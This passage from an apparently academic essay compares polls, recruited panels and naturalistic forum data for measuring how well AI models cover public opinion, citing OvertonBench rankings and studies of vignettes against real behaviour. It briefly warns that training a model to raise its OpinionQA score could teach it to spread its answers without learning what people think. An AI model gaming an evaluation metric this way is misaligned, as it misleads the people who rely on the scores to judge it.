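Covering more questions or smaller groups quickly becomes expensive. If a religious minority makes up 10% of the population, about six of the 60 people who answer an OvertonBench question will belong to it. Getting 60 members of the minority for each question would take ten times as many participants, unless the researchers recruited minority members separately. Wu and Bodhwani point out that narrower reference groups are informative only with enough data to support the estimates.

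Panel members are also unusual in ways that demographic quotas don't correct for. OvertonBench's participants, for instance, had all signed up to do online tasks for money. PRISM's British and American samples were meant to match the census but differed somewhat from recent figures. Its participants as a whole were disproportionately White, Western and educated, and all spoke English.

Still, a recruited panel has a clear advantage over a forum. Researchers assign the questions and limit how much each person contributes, so a few keen participants can't write most of the opinions.

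### Participants who let AI answer

Participants may ask a chatbot to answer for them. Kirk and colleagues discouraged people from submitting AI-written responses, but we can't tell from that instruction how many complied. The harm depends on which part of the task the chatbot performs.

In OvertonBench, a participant might have a chatbot write their opinion but still vote and rate the replies without its help. This would have little effect on the coverage scores, because the program groups people by their votes and the score uses their ratings. It would harm the automated version more, because that version uses the written opinion to predict how the person would feel.

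The damage is greater if an AI agent completes the whole session. Suppose 54 people form seven groups on some question, and a model's reply covers three of them, so its coverage is 0.43. Another six participants leave the task to the same chatbot, which votes similarly each time. The program will probably put these six in an eighth group. If the reply comes from a similar model, it may well satisfy that group too, which would raise its coverage to 0.50 even though it represents no more people.

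Checking how much each group's members agree wouldn't expose the problem, because the artificial group would probably agree more than any real one. Researchers could look for sessions with nearly identical votes, or interview some participants by voice and compare the results. The Danish guests had little chance to consult a chatbot because they were arguing with one another on the radio, but interviewing 60 people per question this way would cost far more than using an online form.

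## Whether to rely on naturalistic evaluation

Three claims support naturalistic evaluation, all of them largely true: real questions resemble the ones a chatbot receives in use, people raise views that no test-writer foresaw, and free text contains reasons as well as verdicts. Only the first favours naturalistic data in particular, because people recruited to write in their own words can also raise unforeseen views and explain their reasons.

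### Sampling situations as well as people

The argument for real questions goes back to the psychologist Egon Brunswik. In *Perception and the Representative Design of Psychological Experiments* (1956), he objected that psychologists carefully sampled the people they tested but not the situations they tested them in. An experiment with 200 subjects and one laboratory task supports conclusions about other people, but hardly any about other tasks. Brunswik's alternative, representative design, was to sample situations from the environment the conclusions are meant to apply to. To study how well people judge size, for example, he had a student stop at irregular moments in daily life and estimate the size of whatever was in view.

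A model's average score depends on the mix of situations too:

average score in use = Σ (share of questions of each kind) × (score on that kind)

The results of Poole-Dayan and colleagues show that the share of political questions can change which model scores higher. When viewpoints count in proportion to the people who hold them, o4-mini's coverage was 0.540 on the 15 political questions and 0.468 on the other 45. DeepSeek V3 scored 0.269 and 0.617. By these figures, o4-mini scores higher overall if more than about 35% of questions are political, and DeepSeek V3 scores higher otherwise. In OvertonBench the share is 25%, so DeepSeek V3 comes out ahead. In the chatbot conversations behind IssueBench, English messages on political matters were only about 2% of the total, which would favour DeepSeek V3 even more. Researchers can get that share only from records of real use.

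Naturalistic data isn't necessarily representative. Brunswik wanted representative sampling, but researchers usually select their cases deliberately. The Moral Dilemma Dataset has nearly equal numbers of dilemmas at each level of agreement, and PRISM asked participants to raise something controversial. Invented questions that matched the mix of topics in a chatbot's logs might better represent how people use the chatbot than either dataset does.

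Researchers often defend natural material by appealing to "ecological validity", a term that also comes from Brunswik. He used it for the correlation between a cue, such as the size of an image in the eye, and a fact about the world, such as the size of the object. Today the term is usually used more broadly to mean resemblance to real life, which is harder to check. *Value Portrait* (2025), for example, offers ecologically valid test items in place of standard psychological questionnaires. Models have probably seen those questionnaires in training, and an item such as "I am talkative" is too abstract to apply clearly to a language model. These are good reasons to replace the questionnaires, but they don't show that the new items have the same mix of topics as real use.

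### Unforeseen views and stated reasons

Models that write test queries favour some topics over others, as human test-writers do. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of over 3,000 values and had models write user queries that set the two values in each pair against each other. Although the pairs were random, the models' queries differed in style and in their most common topics. The researchers therefore divided the query writing among three models, two from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. This widens the range of queries, but it can't reveal a topic that all three models neglect.

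A large group of people is more likely to raise a rare view. If a share q of the contributors would state the view, and there are n of them, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If 2% of the public holds a view, a random sample of 60 people has a 70% chance of including at least one person who holds it. A forum discussion with 500 contributors has a 63% chance, even if people with that view are ten times less likely to join in. This skew would make an estimate of how common the view is badly wrong, but it matters much less when the aim is to find which views exist. However, if everyone who holds a view avoids the forum, collecting more threads will not reveal it.

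The reasons people give help separate disagreements about values from disagreements about facts. Two readers may both condemn the person who asked a flatmate to stop cooking fish, one because she thinks nobody should restrict a flatmate's cooking, the other because he mistook a polite request for an order. A poll would record the same verdict for both, but their comments would show that the second reader might change his mind if he reread the post. People choose their public reasons to suit an audience, so a comment is better evidence of what someone considers a respectable argument than of what persuaded them. For Overton pluralism, a reply should usually include the respectable argument.

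### Objections to natural data

People who volunteer opinions on forums are not a sample of any defined population, so their skew adds an error of unknown size. This is a nearly decisive objection to using their comments to estimate what share of people hold a view. It matters much less for a claim that an AI's reply omits a view, because a few comments are enough to show that people hold it.

The objection also applies more to opinions than to questions. A company that samples its own chatbot's logs has a complete list of what users asked, which is a better sampling frame than most pollsters have. But it still has to recruit people to give their opinions on those questions.

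Natural cases also differ in many ways at once. A model might be harsher than human commenters towards people who have quarrelled with their parents, but those posts may also be longer, involve more money and come from younger writers. We can't tell from the posts alone which feature accounts for the difference. Brunswik's answer was that the way features occur together is part of the environment, and that separating them creates cases people rarely meet.

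There is some evidence that a more familiar setting can change a result. Many psychologists use trolley problems, which ask whether to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of several. Earlier work had found that people's judgments depended on the role of the person making the decision. *The outlandish, the realistic, and the real* (Gold, Pulford and Colman, 2014) found that this effect reversed in a problem with the same structure but a more familiar setting. Researchers who want both control and realism can start from a real post, change one detail and ask new people to judge both versions.

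Naturalistic studies are hard to repeat because users delete posts, companies keep logs private, and two teams may sort the same comments into different viewpoints. Publishing a fixed dataset helps, although it will go out of date and may end up in training data.

However, a repeatable method isn't necessarily an accurate one. *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (2026) had models estimate the opinion shares on 961 items and ran identical batches twice. For the four models checked this way, the two runs' errors correlated at 0.92 to 0.96, and averaging the runs improved on the better one by only 1–3%. The models were consistent largely because they made the same mistakes each time. With naturalistic data, if new threads on an old question give a different result, the researcher at least learns how much the original result depended on one group of commenters.

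A harder problem is that a view's popularity doesn't determine whether it is reasonable. Sorensen and colleagues' definition counts a widespread prejudice as reasonable because many people agree with it, while a sound argument that only a few specialists know can count only on the strength of its evidence.

Polls and recruited panels also pick up unreasonable views, but free text can include the reasons behind them. A poll might show that 12% of people would refuse a new vaccine. Their comments would show how many cite a documented side effect and how many think the vaccine contains a microchip. Someone still has to decide which of these views belong in the reference. A researcher who removes unreasonable views should publish them, along with the rule for removing them, so that critics can put them back and recalculate the coverage.

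### Whether the data change the verdict

OvertonBench provides the clearest example of a ranking that depends on the questions. These are the coverage scores weighted by the number of people who hold each viewpoint, adjusted for differences in difficulty between questions, with each model's rank in brackets:

| Model | 15 political questions | 45 questions from PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 0.540 (1) | 0.468 (8) |
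| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.397 (2) | 0.560 (2) |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.375 (3) | 0.531 (4) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.316 (4) | 0.540 (3) |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.269 (5) | 0.617 (1) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.250 (6) | 0.488 (7) |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.249 (7) | 0.504 (6) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.177 (8) | 0.530 (5) |

The rank correlation between the two columns is only 0.07, so the order on one set barely predicts the order on the other. Most of the disagreement comes from o4-mini, and without it the correlation is about 0.6. When every viewpoint counts equally, the correlation is about −0.66, and DeepSeek V3 goes from last on the political questions to first on the others.

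o4-mini's first place on the political questions is much better supported than its last place on the PRISM questions. Its lead over the average model on the political questions would be very unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.0001), but its shortfall on the PRISM questions is only just significant at the usual 0.05 level (p = 0.042). If all eight models were equally good and the tests were independent, at least one model would still reach that level about a third of the time.

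The political questions in the table came from researchers studying slant and the others from ordinary people taking part in PRISM, but the two sets also differ in subject, size and the number of viewpoints per question. The reversal is good evidence that a ranking from one set may not hold for another, but these other differences make it hard to tell whether the origin of the questions caused it. Poole-Dayan and colleagues sensibly conclude that researchers should test models on several kinds of question before calling any of them the most pluralistic.

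The choice of measure may matter as much as the choice of questions. The correlation between coverage and political neutrality was −0.41, but it rests on only seven models. Among the 21 possible pairs of these models, the one with higher coverage was more slanted in 13 and less slanted in eight. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.89 to 0.50, and if there were no true relationship, seven models would produce a correlation at least this strong about 36% of the time. The data are therefore compatible with a strong trade-off between neutrality and coverage, no relationship, or a moderate tendency for neutral models to cover more. The two scores are not interchangeable, however, because interchangeable scores would have ranked the two models the same way in every pair.

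Other researchers have compared questionnaires with different kinds of test. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) compares the profile that a model gets from a questionnaire with the probabilities it assigns to text expressing the same traits or values, and concludes that questionnaires misrepresent how models behave. One weakness it examines is that it is easy to tell what questionnaire items are meant to measure. It also lists earlier comparisons, which used alternatives such as invented scenarios, behavioural tasks and open-ended opinions. Researchers built most of these alternatives too, so the comparisons help to show that questionnaires can mislead, but not that natural data would do better.

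No study appears to have tested the same models on matched survey items, synthetic scenarios and natural questions, with human answers to all three. Such a study would be fairly simple to design. Researchers could choose 50 topics, find a poll item and a real user's question on each, and write a matching scenario. They could then put all 150 items to the same models and to random samples of the same population. If the models ranked in the same order on all three types of item, poll items alone would be enough for ranking them. If the order changed, differences in topic couldn't explain it, because the topics would be matched.

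### What people say and what they do

Social scientists have tested whether people's answers to invented cases match their real decisions. If they don't match, a model can perfectly reproduce the human answers used in an evaluation and still misrepresent how people behave.

Until 2003, some Swiss municipalities held referendums on immigrants' applications for citizenship. Voters received a leaflet with a short description of each applicant and voted by secret ballot. Because the leaflets recorded what voters knew about the applicants, researchers could estimate how much each trait affected the vote, which is rarely possible with natural data. *Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior* (Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto, 2015) compares the real votes with how 1,979 Swiss citizens from the same municipalities responded to invented applicants.

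In the referendums, the share of votes against applicants from Turkey and Yugoslavia was 15 to 19 percentage points higher than the share against similar applicants from the Netherlands. Most other traits had little effect. The best survey format showed two invented applicants side by side in a table and asked for a decision on each. It reproduced the difference by country of origin almost exactly, and its average error over 21 estimated effects was 2 percentage points.

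That average makes the results look slightly better than they are, because many of the real effects were close to zero and so easy to match. Another format, a short paragraph about one applicant at a time, looked the most like the real leaflets. Its average error was only 4 points, but it missed the main finding, showing no statistically clear penalty for any country of origin.

Inattention is a likely reason. Among people who read one paragraph at a time, 72% accepted every applicant, compared with 56% of those who saw two applicants in a table. Getting people to take the decision seriously seems to have mattered more than making it look real. This is a reason to doubt a simple version of Brunswik's argument, in which any test improves as it becomes more like real life.

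Even the best format predicted that 21% of the real applicants would be turned down, when 37% were. The survey took place more than ten years after the last referendum, though other polls suggest that attitudes to immigration had stayed fairly stable in these places. The choice of respondents also mattered, because the penalty for Turkish and Yugoslav applicants disappeared when students and staff at a Zurich university judged invented pairs. So invented cases can show which details influence people, if the right people judge them, but they are a poor guide to how many people would say yes.

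Answers to a hypothetical moral dilemma matched behavior less closely in a Belgian experiment. Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, brought 192 students one at a time into a room with two cages, one holding five mice and the other a single mouse. An experimenter told each student that the five mice would get a painful but non-lethal shock in 20 seconds unless the student pressed a button to send the shock to the single mouse. No mouse was actually shocked. Another 83 students only read a description of the situation. Of those who read it, 34% said they wouldn't press the button, but only 16% of the students in the room didn't press it.

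The students had also rated ten standard hypothetical dilemmas. Those ratings predicted the answers of the students who read about the mice. For the students in the room, the ratings predicted how much doubt and discomfort they felt, but not what they chose. One weakness of this comparison is that the students who read about the mice went on to that question after rating the dilemmas, which may have made their answers more consistent, while the students in the room had rated the dilemmas one or two weeks earlier.

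The difference in prediction is also less certain than it first appeared. In a reply to critics, Bostyn and Roets (2019) accept that the ratings did not predict hypothetical answers significantly better than real choices, and that the experiment was too small to test this. In a later experiment by Bostyn's group, which used painful but medically safe shocks to people, answers to hypothetical dilemmas did predict real choices to some extent. This dispute does not affect the gap between 34% and 16%.

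*Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence* proposes that the gap reflects a general response bias, in which students weighed the mice the same way in both versions but were readier to act when the cages were in front of them. If so, it would be a mistake to infer a moral principle from the choice, as tests that assign values to a model's choices do. The hypothetical share would still be no better as an estimate of behaviour.

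The size of the gap probably depends on the case. *Validating a willingness to share measure of a vignette experiment* summarises theoretical reasons to expect intentions to match behaviour more closely when people have control over the outcome and little to lose. Invented questions about noisy neighbours may therefore be safer to rely on than ones about reporting a crime.

Dilemmas based on real events are a possible compromise. *Deontology and Utilitarianism in Real Life* took its cases from history. Participants found them more plausible and less absurd than trolley problems, spent longer on them and took them more seriously. This doesn't prove their answers were closer to what they would have done. Historical cases have an extra drawback for testing models, because a model may know how the event ended and what people later said about it.

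People's opinions about imagined dilemmas are also worth knowing, even if they don't predict what people do. Bostyn and Roets agree with some of their critics on this, partly because people judge one another's decisions. People also ask chatbots for such judgments, for example whether a friend acted wrongly.

### Whether a model should match a population

The mouse experiment can't determine whether a model meant to match people should match what they say or what they do. Among students, 34% said they would decline to press the button, but 16% declined when they faced the choice.

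Santurkar and colleagues doubted from the start that models should aim to match human opinion. They describe OpinionQA as a probe for finding failures, "not as a benchmark that should be indiscriminately optimized". A model that matched Americans' opinions perfectly would also repeat their prejudices. No single set of answers can match both Democrats and Republicans on abortion, and making models easier to steer towards a group's views could create echo chambers.

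OpinionQA's scoring formula is another reason for caution, because an even spread of answers scores well when people are polarised. Developers who trained a model to raise its score might teach it to spread its answers without teaching it anything about what people think.

Whether a model's answers should match the distribution of public opinion depends mostly on what the answers are for. A researcher who uses a model to try out a questionnaire wants it to answer as the public would, prejudices included. Someone who asks whether to report a colleague for drinking at work wants good advice. If the public splits 60–40 on that question, a model that matched the public would give one answer 60% of the time and the opposite answer 40% of the time, so the advice each person got would depend on chance. An answer that sets out the main considerations on each side would be more useful, and writing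 it requires information about the views people hold but not the exact share who hold each one.

There is still good reason to measure how far a chatbot's opinions are from a population's, even when nobody wants to reduce that distance to zero. Without an outside reference, its developers may mistake their own views for neutral ones. They can easily defend a gap on whether vaccines cause autism, but they need more justification for one on whether to use gender-inclusive language, which GPT-4o-mini consistently favoured in IssueBench. It makes sense to ask developers to explain each large gap, and to correct only those that have no good explanation.

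### Matching the data to the purpose

None of the methods discussed here can replace a random sample of people for estimating how common an opinion is. In *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, the best model, Claude Fable 5.2, estimated opinion shares about as accurately as a random sample of 23 people would. On an evenly split question, a sample that size has a standard error of about 10 percentage points, so the model's estimates are useful for planning a poll but not for replacing one. Having the model answer as 16 different personas gave no improvement (equivalent to 22.0 respondents, compared with 23.2 for a direct estimate). Combining all 16 models helped very little, because their errors overlapped.

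Wu and Bodhwani argue that each kind of pluralism needs its own evidence. The same is true of the other purposes. An audit of a deployed model needs several kinds of evidence, because it should cover the questions users actually ask and compare the model's replies with the opinions of people the researchers can describe.

| Purpose | Most suitable data | Check it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Estimating how common each view is | A poll of a random sample, with recent answers | Compare the model's error with the noise floor, report subgroups separately, and count the minority answers that the model never gives |
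| Finding views that a model leaves out | Forum threads and reviews from several sites, plus free text from recruited people | Ask people who hold each view whether the reply states it, and publish any views removed as unreasonable |
| Isolating a cause | Pairs of scenarios that differ in one detail, preferably adapted from real cases | Have people from the relevant population judge both versions, and repeat the comparison in a second setting |
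| Auditing a deployed model | A random sample of real conversations, with recruited people's opinions on the same questions | Confirm that the sample has the same mix of topics as actual use, test any LLM judge against human ratings, and repeat the audit when the model changes |
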